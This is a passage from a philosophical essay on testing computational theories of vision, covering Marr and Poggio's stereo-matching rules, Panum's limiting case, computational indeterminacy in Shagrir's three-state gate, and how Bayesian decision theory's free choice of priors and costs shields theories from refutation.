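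Marr and Poggio also said that if the range turned out to be much larger, false matches would become a problem again, and a network like the one from 1976 could remove them within each filter size. So even the failure of this prediction would refute only the new algorithm, leaving the task and the two rules unchanged.

### One line against two

Panum's limiting case tests the uniqueness rule more directly. One eye sees a single vertical line, and the other sees two identical lines close together. People usually see two lines at different depths, as if the brain had matched the single line with both of the others. But apparent depth alone doesn't prove that the brain made both matches, because a line with no partner also appears at some depth.

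*The 'uniqueness constraint' and binocular masking* (McKee, Bravo and colleagues, 1995) added masking as a second measure. Masking occurs when a bar shown to one eye makes it harder to notice a small increase in the contrast of a bar shown to the other. McKee's group had previously found that this effect depends on whether the brain matches the two bars. In the new experiment, the right eye saw two bars 7 minutes of arc apart, and the left eye saw one bar positioned halfway between them. The bars appeared for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for observers to complete a deliberate eye movement.

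If the left-eye bar matched only one right-eye bar on each trial, and not always the same one, each right-eye bar would be masked only some of the time. The smallest contrast increase observers could detect would then be lower than with a single bar in each eye. If the left-eye bar matched both, this threshold should be the same in the two arrangements, and it nearly was. One observer needed an increase of 9.3 percent contrast with two right-eye bars and 9.7 percent with one, while another needed 11.6 and 13.0 percent. Two observers also judged depth, and each of the paired bars appeared at roughly the depth it had when shown without the other. All four observers knew the study's purpose, which is less worrying for contrast thresholds than for depth judgments. McKee and colleagues concluded that uniqueness is not an absolute constraint on human stereo matching.

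Shi, He and colleagues (2023), in *The matching rule of Panum's limiting case and its influencing factors*, reached a different conclusion. They showed 12 people a bent orange line in one eye and two bent white lines in the other, also for 200 milliseconds, and asked how many orange lines they saw. People reported one orange line about as often as in a control display where the first eye saw one orange line and one white line. Shi and colleagues inferred that the single line matches each of the other two in rapid alternation. But color may be a poor guide to matching, because when people fuse a red object with a green one, the colors can alternate while the depth stays the same. Alternation also doesn't easily explain McKee's thresholds, because a bar that is matched only part of the time should be masked less.

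The double-nail illusion gives the uniqueness rule better support. A viewer holds two nails upright about 30 centimeters from the face, one a few millimeters behind the other and both in line with the nose. If the viewer's eyes converge on a point between the nails, the nails appear side by side. Each eye sees two nails, so there are four possible matches. Two correspond to the real nails, which have different disparities, and the other two to imaginary nails side by side, which have the same disparity.

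With the same settings, the small network above makes the same mistake as people. Each side-by-side match has one supporter and two rivals, for a total of 1 − 2 × ½ + 1 = 1, and stays on. Each real match has two rivals and no supporter, for a total of 0, and switches off. This is good evidence for the rules, because someone who knew only that the visual system recovers depth would expect people to see the nails where they are.

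Together, the two cases raise the question of why people don't see extra nails if the brain lets one line match two others. McKee and colleagues noted that a preference for matches at the same depth could explain this. A rule that Eric Grimson had proposed could also explain it. The rule allows an item two matches but drops a match if both of its items have another partner.

Others have relaxed the uniqueness rule. *How the venetian blind percept emerges from the laminar cortical dynamics* describes a network in which rival matches inhibit but don't always eliminate each other, and the network reproduces McKee's masking result. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Stereo Correspondence Problem*, Read gives every possible match a probability instead of looking for one partner for each point.

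### Which assumption to blame

Marr and Poggio's 1979 algorithm complicates the view that McKee's result refutes their computational theory but leaves open which algorithm the brain uses. The algorithm searches for matches from each eye separately and accepts a match if it is the only candidate for an item in one of the images. In Panum's limiting case, each of the two lines has only one candidate, the single line in the other eye, so the algorithm accepts both matches. Marr and Poggio knew that it would accept a match that was unique from only one eye. They considered this safe because the uniqueness rule rests on a fact about the world, so such cases should be rare.

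The small network gives a different result. The two possible matches are rivals with no supporters, so each has a total of ½ and both switch off. With no active rivals, each then has a total of 1 and both switch back on, and this cycle repeats forever. The same rule therefore leads to a double match in one algorithm and to no stable answer in another, and neither algorithm chooses a single match.

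This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem, which takes its name from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory T usually implies a prediction P only with the help of auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and …) implies P.

If P turns out to be false, at least one of the statements in the brackets is false, but we can't infer from this which one.

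Researchers have explained the depth seen in Panum's limiting case in several ways. One proposal is that the second line has no match and that small eye movements make the matched line appear at a different depth from it. Ono, Shimono and Shibuta (1992), in *Occlusion as a depth cue in the Wheatstone-Panum limiting case*, tested another proposal, that the visual system takes one line to be hidden behind the other in one eye's view. Under either explanation, a defender of the uniqueness rule can keep it by giving up the assumption that apparent depth reveals a match. McKee's masking experiment makes this defence harder, because an unmatched bar should largely escape masking.

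The stated task and physical facts narrow the choice further. Suppose two thin rods stand one behind the other as seen from the left eye. The left image contains one line and the right image contains two, which is Panum's limiting case. The physical fact still holds, because each rod is in only one place. But the left image's single line corresponds to two rods, which violates the assumption that each item in an image corresponds to one thing in the world. Marr and Poggio had stated this assumption and used the goldfish example to show that it fails for brightness values, and the rods show that it can fail for lines too.

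This also suggests where to expect exceptions. Double matches should occur when an item in one eye's image could stand for two objects along the same line of sight, but not when each item has its own partner in the other image. The double-nail illusion fits this prediction, since each eye's image contains two nails and people perceive two. A researcher who knew the rule but not the reason for it would have no principled way to predict which displays should break it.

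### Transparent surfaces and Venetian blinds

The continuity rule fails in scenes such as the view through a lace curtain, where neighboring points may belong to surfaces at very different distances. Weinshall (1991), in *The Matching of Doubly Ambiguous Stereograms*, studied a version of this by placing two copies of a sparse random-dot pattern in each eye's image, with a different gap between the copies in each eye. Every dot then had four possible matches, as in the double-nail illusion. People saw up to four transparent layers, about 6 minutes of arc apart. When two subjects viewed an isolated group of dots with the same four possible matches, they saw only one pair. The surrounding dots therefore affect the matching, as the continuity rule requires, but people don't see a single smooth surface.

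Weinshall also tested whether each dot had more than one match. The original pattern filled 9 percent of the positions. The four layers should have an average density of 4.5 percent if every dot had one disparity, and each layer should have a density of 9 percent if every dot had all its possible matches. Subjects adjusted a second display until its layers looked as dense as those in the first. Of the four who learned to do this accurately, the best three gave an average of 5.1 percent. With an 11 percent pattern, the predictions were 5.5 and 11 percent, and the average was 6.2 percent.

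This favors uniqueness within textured surfaces, though not decisively. A harder version of the task gave densities about halfway between the predictions, but Weinshall considered those results less reliable. The display based on Panum's limiting case gave 6.25 percent, also between 4.5 and 9.

Transparency is consistent with the physical fact behind the continuity rule, because each layer can be smooth, but it contradicts the further claim that jumps in depth take up only a small part of an image. The 1976 network would probably have trouble with transparency because it fills the gaps between dots, so two layers would spread into each other's lines of sight and compete. K. Prazdny's algorithm, which Weinshall discusses, weakens the continuity rule by tolerating larger differences in disparity between items that are farther apart.

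The Venetian-blind effect appears to break the continuity rule even without transparency. If vertical stripes are slightly narrower in one eye than in the other, people see a single slanted surface. If the difference is large, they see a row of small slanted slats, even though a single surface would fit the images and be smoother. In *The venetian-blind effect*, Vlaskamp, Guan and Banks (2013) asked four observers to view such patterns while looking left, straight ahead and right. The observers' answers fitted a preference for disparities near zero much better than a preference for surfaces that face the viewer (average squared errors of 0.0002 and 0.0123). In a second experiment, where the edges of the display suggested a surface facing the viewer, the answers shifted somewhat toward the preference for such surfaces.

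The limited range of the 1979 algorithm might predict the slats, though the continuity rule alone doesn't. The algorithm can match only a limited range of disparities around the point where the eyes are aimed. A steeply slanted surface soon exceeds that range, and a different pair of stripes then becomes the nearest match. If this produces the slats, the breaks between them should move when the eyes move, and Vlaskamp and colleagues report that they do. The slats may therefore reflect a limit of the algorithm rather than refute the continuity rule.

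### Questioning the stimulus and the task

Another way to defend a theory of vision is to argue that the laboratory images are unrepresentative. *When is a disparity not a disparity?* argues that the matching problem may be a product of random-dot patterns. Natural surfaces have gradients of texture, and on this view there is a unique transformation from one eye's image of a surface to the other's, with no false matches to remove. This is a good reason not to judge an algorithm only by its success with dots. But people can see depth in random-dot stereograms, so a complete theory of human stereo vision has to explain how.

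In *Stereopsis without correspondence*, Read (2023) argues that praying mantises, which use stereo vision to decide when to strike at prey, don't need to match points or build a map of depth. In Read's simulations, two simpler algorithms that don't calculate disparity could still turn toward the nearer of two targets. If a theory gives the mantis's visual system only the task of deciding when to strike, a double match would not count against it, because the theory doesn't require each point to be matched only once.

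The matching task has better support in humans. Human stereo vision gives precise depth near the center of gaze, reveals objects that are perfectly camouflaged in each eye's image, and can separate several transparent layers. Doing all this would be difficult without working out, at least approximately, which parts of the two images belong together.

### Marr on being proved wrong

In the 1976 working paper, Marr left open whether the brain used the cooperative network or a simpler procedure that scans a scene with eye movements. He counted it in the stereo theory's favor that experiments could refute it, but he also thought that even a false theory would be valuable because it had the correct form for a theory in the field. This is reasonable, but it holds the approach to a different standard than the theory. Experiments on Panum's limiting case can count against a rule about matching, but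 they can't show that it is wrong to begin a theory of vision with a task and facts about the world.

The paper also contains a prediction about brain injury, based on Marr's theory of how people recognize shapes. Elizabeth Warrington and A. M. Taylor had described patients with damage to the right parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, who had difficulty recognizing objects from unconventional views. For example, the patients could recognize a water pail from the side but had trouble recognizing it from above. Warrington and Taylor did not define what makes a view unconventional.

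Marr's theory represents an object as a kind of stick figure, whose sticks are the long axes of the object's parts. Seen from the side, a pail has an obvious axis from top to bottom. Seen from above, this axis points almost straight at the viewer and is so foreshortened that it is hard to recover from the image. Marr therefore predicted that these patients would have difficulty with views in which an important axis is foreshortened. Such views are common. For example, a person facing a camera sees its lens foreshortened.

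This prediction mainly tests the representation, which belongs to the algorithmic level. It also assumes, among other things, that the injury affects the step that depends on the axis. The pail alone is a weak test because viewing it from above both shortens its axis and hides much of its side. A better test would compare two kinds of view, one that shortens the axis but keeps an object's distinctive features visible and one that hides those features but leaves the axis long. If the patients had trouble only when the features were hidden, Marr would have been wrong about the stick figures, though he could still have been right that the visual system recovers an object's three-dimensional shape.

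## The argument that a computational theory needs a functional account to be tested

McKee's experiment with paired bars and Marr's prediction about the water pail both tested theories that came with a task, such as matching two images or recognizing an object. A researcher who claims only that a patch of brain tissue computes a certain mapping has no task to appeal to. According to one argument, nobody could then refute the claim:

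1. A bare computational theory is only the claim that a system computes a certain mapping, f.
2. The same physical activity fits many mappings, depending on the encoding, which is the rule that specifies which physical states stand for which inputs and outputs.
3. If an output doesn't match f, a defender can blame noise, a fault or approximation, unless there is a standard for what counts as success.
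4. Only a functional account can settle the encoding, the relevant inputs and the standard of success.

Therefore, without a functional account, no observation can refute the theory.

This argument is a reconstruction. Philosophers have defended its parts separately, mostly while asking what makes a physical device compute one thing rather than another. The conclusion about testing is a further step.

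The first premise matches Egan's view that a mathematical description of a system is independent of its environment and of the ability it supports. But Egan would reject the conclusion, because theorists do change the mapping when the evidence goes against it. One of Egan's examples is Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of how people process language. Marcus started with a standard parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, and modified it to fit what people can and can't do until no textbook description of it was accurate.

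The second premise has wide support. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that a system's physical workings do not determine which mapping it computes, except in special cases. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) support the last two premises in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*. They hold that a system can miscompute only if it has a purpose that it fails to fulfil, and that no actual computation takes place "outside of a functional context". Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, agrees that something outside the device must determine what it computes, but thinks that this external factor is what the device's states represent.

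These claims are about what makes it true that a device computes a mapping, not how anyone could discover that it doesn't. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* comes closer to the question of testing. Color vision scientists debate whether the brain adds the signals from different types of cone cell or compares them, and Richmond points out that if the brain trivially did both, neither model could make a unique prediction.

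### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the objection, reached above, is that no test is possible without a functional account. A weaker version is that tests are possible but less severe. A test is severe if a false theory would probably fail it. Suppose someone claims that a machine adds. Entering 2 and 2 is a poor test because a machine that multiplies would also return 4. Entering 2 and 3 is a better test because adding gives 5 and multiplying gives 6. According to the weaker version, someone who knows what a system is for can choose better tests and will have fewer ways to explain away a failure.

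A functional account doesn't guarantee a severe test, however. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, a discussion among neuroscientists, Stephanie Palmer describes testing whether cells in the retina carry as much information about the near future as is mathematically possible. This theory already included a function, prediction. The cells came close to the limit, but reviewers were hostile, and Palmer checked whether the result followed from what was already known about these cells. A standard model of the cells, given the same images, fell short of the limit. Other scientists then took the finding more seriously, because the obvious alternative explanation had failed.

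Both versions differ from the objection that a computational theory is untestable without an account of the mechanism. To answer that objection, researchers would examine the system's parts, whereas to answer this one they would look outside the system for its function. These are separate tasks, since an engineer could know every transistor in a circuit and still not know what the circuit is for.

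### Shagrir's three-state device

In 2001 Shagrir described a device that fits two different mappings at once. In the version that Fresco and colleagues use, it has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (1–2 volts), middle (3–4 volts) or high (5–6 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case:

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 middle | Input 2 high |
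|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | low | middle | middle |
| **Input 1 middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **Input 1 high** | middle | middle | high |

Engineers usually describe such circuits as logic gates, which have only two values, 0 and 1. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. To describe Shagrir's device as a logic gate, one has to put the middle state in the same group as either the high state or the low state. In both cases low voltages stand for 0 and high voltages for 1, but the results differ:

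| Inputs | Output if middle counts as 1 | Output if middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mapping** | OR | AND |

For example, inputs of 5.5 and 1.5 volts produce an output of about 3.5 volts. If the dividing line is between 2 and 3 volts, the device has turned 1 and 0 into 1, as an OR gate should. If the line is between 4 and 5 volts, the same voltages mean it has turned 1 and 0 into 0, as an AND gate should.

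Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this problem of how to group physical states from the problem of how to interpret the groups. Suppose everyone agrees to group the middle and high states together. The device is an OR gate if that group stands for 1 and the low state for 0, but an AND gate if the labels are swapped. Piccinini has replied that swapping the labels doesn't change how the system works or what it can do, and that the real difficulty is finding the right groups.

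Adding machines can be reinterpreted just as logic gates can. If we read each of the machine's numbers x as standing for 2ˣ, the machine multiplies. It turns 2 and 3 into 5, which under the new reading means it turns 4 and 8 into 32. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths, and because the marks are spaced logarithmically, the total length shows the product.

### Mappings that a device doesn't fit

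A device need not fit every mapping. Exclusive or gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of the nine possible pairs of inputs to Shagrir's device, one produces a low output, one a high output and seven a middle output. Sorting the outputs into two groups divides the nine cases into 1 and 8 or into 2 and 7. But however one sorts the three states of each input into two groups, exclusive or would divide the cases into 4 and 5. No encoding of this kind makes the device compute exclusive or, even if it groups the states differently at each input and at the output. An experimenter therefore need not choose an encoding or know what the device is for to refute the claim that it computes exclusive or.

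A small change to the device lets it compute exclusive or. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Of the nine input combinations, four produce a high output, four a middle output and one a low output. If only the high state counts as 1, the device computes exclusive or, and if the middle state also counts as 1, it computes OR. The number of mappings a device fits therefore depends on its physical behavior, which experimenters can measure.

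The indeterminacy becomes unlimited only if the encoding is unrestricted. Richmond uses a well-known kind of example, in which a rock "adds" 5 and 7. If the rock's state in the first second stands for 5, its state in the next second for 7, and its state in the third for 12, then the rock has gone from 5 and 7 to 12. A similar trick works for anything that has been in three different states, and more elaborate versions seem to show that a rock can carry out almost any computation.

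The rock example depends on choosing the encoding after the event. It includes no way to give the rock 5 and 8 and see whether it returns 13, so no result could count against the claim that the rock adds. Popper made the same complaint about Freud and Adler. David Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring a computing system to have the right causal structure, which covers what it would have done with other inputs. He accepts that some systems still perform more than one computation, and this doesn't alarm him. Richmond proposes to stop asking what makes something a computer. Epidemiologists' models can help explain how disinformation spreads without anyone supposing that disinformation is literally a virus. In Richmond's view, computational models of the brain are likewise borrowed tools for describing causes and effects.

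It seems reasonable to require that encodings be stated in advance and apply to new inputs, because scientists require this of any measurement. Under that restriction, premise 2 is true but much weaker than the strong version needs. Each description of Shagrir's device rules out some outputs. The AND description, which puts the dividing line between 4 and 5 volts, would be false if inputs of 5.5 and 1.5 volts ever produced 5.5 volts. The device passes both tests because both descriptions are true of it. They compete only as answers to a further question, such as which one explains what the device contributes to a larger machine.

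### What settles the encoding

Fresco and colleagues consider this question by connecting the device to a robotic arm. A low output leaves the arm roughly where it is, at less than 45 degrees; a middle output moves it to between 45 and 90 degrees; and a high output moves it past 90. Watching the arm doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions, since the voltages and movements are the same under both.

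Piccinini suggests that a computing system usually performs its "maximal task", which uses all the differences between its inputs and outputs. The device would then compute a mapping with three values and be neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues reply that computers don't always do this. For example, the arithmetic unit of a processor typically has extra inputs for selecting its operation, and in many contexts it uses only some of its capacities. Natural selection doesn't guarantee an economical design either.

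Fresco and colleagues answer that a system's purpose in its wider environment can settle which function it computes. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors, each of which can detect no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton drifts if both sensors are dark, swims upward if both are in bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. If this behavior exists to find food near the surface, the important distinction is between swimming upward and everything else, so the system computes AND. If it exists to get away from competitors, the important distinction is between drifting and moving in either direction, so the system computes OR. They believe that real nervous systems could raise the same problem.

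Fresco and colleagues discuss an objection that shows how a researcher might settle the encoding without knowing any of this. Suppose that another part of the animal receives the system's output and responds only when that output is above a certain level. This part uses the system as an OR gate if it responds to the signals for both sideways and upward movement, and as an AND gate if it responds only to the signal for upward movement. An engineer could test this in Shagrir's circuit by slowly raising the voltage on the output wire and noting whether the next component switches on at 3 volts or at 5. Fresco and colleagues accept that there is no need to look further in such a case, unless it is also unclear what the next component computes.

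This is a serious problem for premise 4. What the next component responds to is a causal fact. It may reveal the device's causal role in the larger circuit, which is its "function" in Cummins's sense, but we can establish it without knowing what task the circuit serves, what environment it works in or what counts as success.

Fresco and colleagues require more than this because they tie computation to evolutionary history. Suppose some of the plankton move to another continent, where the part that used the AND output still helps the animal but no longer responds to that output. In their view, the light-sensing system has stopped computing, even though its physical structure is the same. If a new part appeared by accident and used the OR output, the system wouldn't yet have the purpose of computing OR, but it could acquire that purpose if the new part kept using the output in a way that helped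 the animal. These verdicts make sense for deciding what the system is supposed to do, but someone who wants to predict how the animal will move needs to know only what the parts respond to.

In Shagrir's example, the difference lies in the connections to the outside world. A gate receives signals from the left and right sides of a robotic hand's gripping surface, and its output is low only when both inputs are low. In one hand, a high voltage means that something is touching that side, so the output is high if there is contact on either side, and OR explains what the hand does. In another hand with the same gate, a low voltage means contact, so the output is low only if there is contact on both sides, and AND is the better explanation. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines what the gate computes. But an experimenter can find out what they represent by pressing on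 each side of the hand and measuring the voltage.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that scientists can identify which computation a cognitive system performs, even though there may seem to be no way to choose between the AND and OR descriptions in the abstract. They accept that the physical workings of a system may not be enough to single out one computational description. But they compare this with underdetermination in physical research, where the available evidence can fit several incompatible theories equally well. Scientists have rational ways of choosing between such theories in practice, and Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that scientists can use the same methods to choose between computational descriptions.

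The comparison is helpful because it removes the impression that computational claims have a special defect. The comparison also counts against the strong version, since a method that supports one hypothesis over its rivals can also count against that hypothesis. It is less of a problem for the weak version, because scientists often prefer a hypothesis that fits well with what else they know, which in biology often includes what an organ is for.

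### A claimed adder that returns 6

The simplest counterexample to the strong version is an adding machine that gives a wrong answer. Suppose someone claims that a machine adds and that the numerals on its keys and display have their usual meanings. An observer enters 2 and 3, and the display shows 6. If E is the encoding, p₁ and p₂ are the states of the keys and p₃ is the state of the display, the claim requires that

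E(p₃) = E(p₁) + E(p₂).

But E(p₃) is 6 and the sum on the right is 5, so the claim is false whether the machine is a cash register, a toy or a sculpture.

Whether the theory can be tested depends largely on specifying E, the mapping from physical states to numbers. Egan's definition of an adder requires only that some such mapping makes the equation hold. Egan says a complete explanation would specify the mapping, but a theorist who doesn't specify it can choose one later to defend the claim that the machine adds. If the machine actually multiplies, the theorist can take each numeral n to stand for log n. The machine then counts as an adder, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. If the machine adds the two numbers and then adds one, the theorist can take each numeral to stand for the next number up. An observer who types 2 and 3 and sees 6 has then entered 3 and 4 and received 7.

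Even this defender can't accommodate every result. If the machine multiplies, 4 and 5 will give 20, and if it adds one to the sum, they will give 10. Either result rules out one of the two encodings. Some results would rule out every encoding in which each numeral always stands for the same number and no two numerals share a number. Suppose that entering 2 and then 3 gives 6, but entering 3 and then 2 gives 7. Since order makes no difference in addition, no encoding of this kind can make the machine an adder.

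#### Did the encoding bring in a purpose?

A supporter of the strong version can reply that the observer was relying on a functional account without noticing. The observer treated the keys as inputs and the display as the output, and ignored the machine's temperature, its noise and how hard someone pressed the keys. The numeral 6 stands for six because people designed the machine for other people to read. An observer from a culture with different numerals would first have to learn what the numeral means. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist has even more to work out.

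The other answer is that where a hypothesis comes from doesn't affect whether evidence can refute it. Knowing what a machine is for may be the easiest way to find an encoding, but one could also copy it from a manual or choose it at random. Once the encoding is written down, the claim "with this encoding, the machine adds" is complete, and a consistently wrong sum refutes it. A researcher can also work out an encoding from some observations and test it on others. In the brainstem network that holds the eyes still, for example, one could record cells at ten eye positions, work out which patterns of activity go with which positions, and then test whether the same rule holds at ten new ones.

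The second answer is a better reply to the strong version. However, it requires testing a mapping and an encoding together, so a failed test doesn't show which is wrong. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, but the experiments on stereo vision showed that it also arises for theories that include a purpose.

#### Is the theory wrong or the machine broken?

A similar dispute arises over what to blame for the 6. Egan points out that a calculator may give wrong answers if it overheats or gets wet. Such errors wouldn't lead anyone to deny that it adds. An eight-digit display also can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. When people call a calculator an adder, they mean something like "it adds when it is working properly and the numbers aren't too large". On this view, an observer who blames the theory for the 6 has already assumed that the machine is working properly, and that assumption requires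 an account of what the machine is for.

The opposing answer treats noise, faults and approximation separately, and noise is the easiest to deal with. Suppose the theory includes a random error rate of about one in a hundred. If the machine gives 6 for 2 and 3 ten times in a row, the probability of this under the theory is at most 1 in 10²⁰. The theory has then failed a severe test, without anyone needing to know the machine's purpose. A defender who won't state an error rate can blame noise indefinitely, but then that refusal, rather than the lack of a functional account, prevents the test.

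A permanent fault is harder to identify because repeating the test doesn't reveal it. When the cash register shows 8 for 3 and 4, we can't tell from its outputs whether it is broken or someone built it to add one to every sum. Either way, the claim that the machine adds in its present condition is false. It might still be true that the machine is supposed to add, but that is a claim about its purpose.

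Only someone with a functional account can therefore excuse a wrong output as a fault. If Fresco and colleagues are right that miscomputation requires a purpose, a bare computational theory can't treat the 6 as a malfunction, because there is nothing the machine was supposed to do. This makes the theory easier to refute in this respect. Egan's standard of correctness doesn't change this, because although 6 is the wrong sum for 2 and 3 by that standard, a mismatch with the mapping doesn't show that the machine ought to match it.

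Approximation gives the strong version's supporters their best case. As the leaky integrator showed, how much error is acceptable depends on the system's job. A researcher who doesn't know the job can still choose a limit in advance, such as 1 percent, and get a clear result about whether the system stays within it, but can't tell whether the limit is sensible.

### Choosing which tests to run

The weak version fits these examples much better. An eight-digit adding machine accepts about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years, so an observer has to choose a sample. Random pairs will soon expose a machine that is usually wrong, but they could easily miss one that fails only when both numbers end in 99. Someone who knows the machine is used in a shop will try such numbers early, because many prices end in 99.

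Researchers studying brain tissue must also decide what to count as an input or output. A cell's firing rate, the exact timing of its signals and the chemicals it releases are all candidates, and each allows many encodings. A researcher who knows that a network helps to hold the eyes still has an obvious reason to compare its activity with eye position. Without that knowledge, a researcher might try a hundred encodings and find one that fits by luck. New recordings could still refute the resulting claim, but a good fit to the first set would be weak evidence for it.

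These benefits depend on the functional account being correct, but as David Barack remarks in the discussion published by The Transmitter, "functions are inferred, not observed". We can watch a heart squeeze, but we have to infer that it is for pumping blood. Researchers often make such inferences from the same behavior that they want to explain. Suppose someone sees 6 on the display and then decides that the machine must be for teaching children to add two numbers and one more. This functional account fits the evidence, but if the display had shown 7, the same person could have decided that the machine was for teaching them to add two more.

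## How free choice of goals, beliefs and costs protects a theory

Anyone who chooses a machine's purpose after seeing its output can make that output look like a success. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, can show how much this freedom protects a theory. It explains a choice by the chooser's beliefs, evidence and costs, and the protection depends on which of these a theorist may adjust after watching the behavior.

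### Two deer with one threshold

A deer hears a rustle, which could be a wolf or the wind, and has to flee or stay. The prior is the probability that the deer gives to each cause before it hears the sound. The likelihood is the probability of that sound if a given cause is present. A loud rustle, for example, might be more likely from a wolf than from the wind. The loss is how bad an action is for the deer under each cause. Staying near a wolf may be fatal, while running from the wind only wastes energy.

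Let A stand for the wolf, B for the wind and x for the sound. The deer "chooses A" if it flees and "chooses B" if it stays. Missing A, by staying when there is a wolf, costs c_A. Missing B, by fleeing from the wind, costs c_B. Correct choices cost nothing. Fleeing then has the lower expected cost when

P(A|x) c_A > P(B|x) c_B.

By Bayes' rule, P(A|x) equals p(x|A)P(A)/p(x), and the same holds for B. The term p(x) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

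p(x|A)/p(x|B) > P(B)c_B / P(A)c_A.

The left side measures how strongly the sound favors a wolf. The right side is the threshold that this evidence has to exceed.

Suppose one deer thinks a wolf is three times as probable as wind and finds missing a wolf and fleeing from the wind equally bad. Its threshold is (¼ × 1)/(¾ × 1), or 1/3. Another deer thinks the two causes equally probable but finds missing a wolf three times as bad as fleeing from the wind. Its threshold is (½ × 1)/(½ × 3), which is also 1/3. Both deer flee from a sound that is half as likely from a wolf as from the wind, and both ignore one that is a quarter as likely. An observer therefore could not tell them apart by recording when they flee, however long the record.

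Beliefs and costs can be exchanged in the same way in more complicated problems, because the best action depends on each prior probability multiplied by the corresponding cost. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) note in *Observing the Observer (I)* that the pair of beliefs and losses behind a decision rule is never unique. *What is value* deliberately uses this freedom to replace an agent's rewards with prior beliefs about which states it will move through, leaving its behavior unchanged.

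The two deer do differ in confidence. After the sound that is half as likely from a wolf, the first should think a wolf is 60 percent likely and the second 33 percent. An experimenter can't ask a deer how confident it is, but could ask a person or offer them a bet. But a bet has its own costs, so it reveals the person's beliefs only if the experimenter knows how much the stakes matter to them.

Even a theorist who is free to choose any priors and costs can't explain every behavior. No threshold would fit a deer that regularly fled from sounds half as likely from a wolf as from another source but ignored sounds twice as likely from a wolf. To save the claim that the deer chooses optimally, the theorist would have to change the likelihoods, perhaps by suggesting that wolves are quieter than anyone had thought. If the experimenter has measured the sounds that wolves make, that suggestion can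 be tested too.

### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied which decision rules could be optimal for some prior. Suppose that 90 percent of the rustles wolves make are loud, compared with 40 percent of those the wind makes, and that each mistake costs 1. The deer has four simple rules to choose from, with these average costs:

| Rule | If there is a wolf | If there is only wind |
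|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 0 | 1 |
| Never flee | 1 | 0 |
| Flee from loud sounds only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flee from soft sounds only | 0.9 | 0.6 |

One rule dominates another if it costs no more under any cause and costs less under at least one. Fleeing only from soft sounds is dominated by fleeing only from loud sounds. The other three rules in the table are admissible, meaning that no other rule dominates them.

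The complete class theorem connects admissible rules with priors. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the simplest version. If there are finitely many possible states of the world and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss under that prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state nonzero probability.

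We can see why by plotting each rule as a point, with its cost under a wolf on one axis and its cost under wind on the other. A deer could also choose between rules at random, which fills in the shape between the points. The admissible rules lie along the lower left edge of this shape. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a prior for which the rule at that point is optimal. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses the same argument for more than two states, with a hyperplane in place of the line.

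Fleeing only from loud sounds is optimal for the deer whenever its prior probability of a wolf is between about 31 and 86 percent. So even an observer who knows the costs and the likelihoods can only narrow the deer's prior to that range.

The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many states. Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity with bell-shaped errors, and the penalty is the square of the mistake. Reporting the measurement is an admissible rule, but no prior makes it Bayes-optimal. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance K, the best estimate is K/(K + 1) times the measurement. For a measurement of 10, this gives 8 when K is 4 and 9.9 when K is 99, but no finite K gives 10. Duanmu and Roy restore the link between admissible and Bayes-optimal rules in such cases by allowing priors that use infinitely large and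 infinitely small numbers. With ordinary priors, a version of the theorem holds if the set of states is compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and each rule's average penalty varies continuously with the state.

Where the theorem applies, the claim that an animal's behavior is Bayes-optimal for some prior is very weak. It means little more than that no other rule would serve the animal at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Both a deer that flees from everything and a deer that never flees can meet this condition. The claim also does not imply that the deer has a prior in its head, because the theorem also applies to a rule an engineer has wired into a simple circuit.

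The claim still excludes fleeing only from soft sounds, because this rule has a higher expected cost than fleeing only from loud sounds under every prior. But this holds only if someone has fixed the costs beforehand. If every action has zero cost, every rule is optimal. Daunizeau and colleagues at one point drop the word "admissible" and say the theorem covers any decision rule, provided that the theorist may choose the costs as well as the beliefs. That is true, but only because a theorist who may choose the costs can always set them to zero.

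### Changing beliefs and costs in the laboratory

Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by controlling how often each state occurs and how much each mistake costs. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) switched people between pairs of priors and costs that call for the same behavior, like those of the two deer. A person who has learned only when to act has no reason to change after the switch. Someone who keeps track of priors and costs separately might notice the new prior before the new costs, which in the deer's problem would temporarily move the threshold from 1/3 to 1. They applied the method to two tasks that earlier researchers had explained in Bayesian terms. The Bayesian account passed in a task about timing intervals but failed in one that required people to adjust to a rotation between their movements and what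 they saw.

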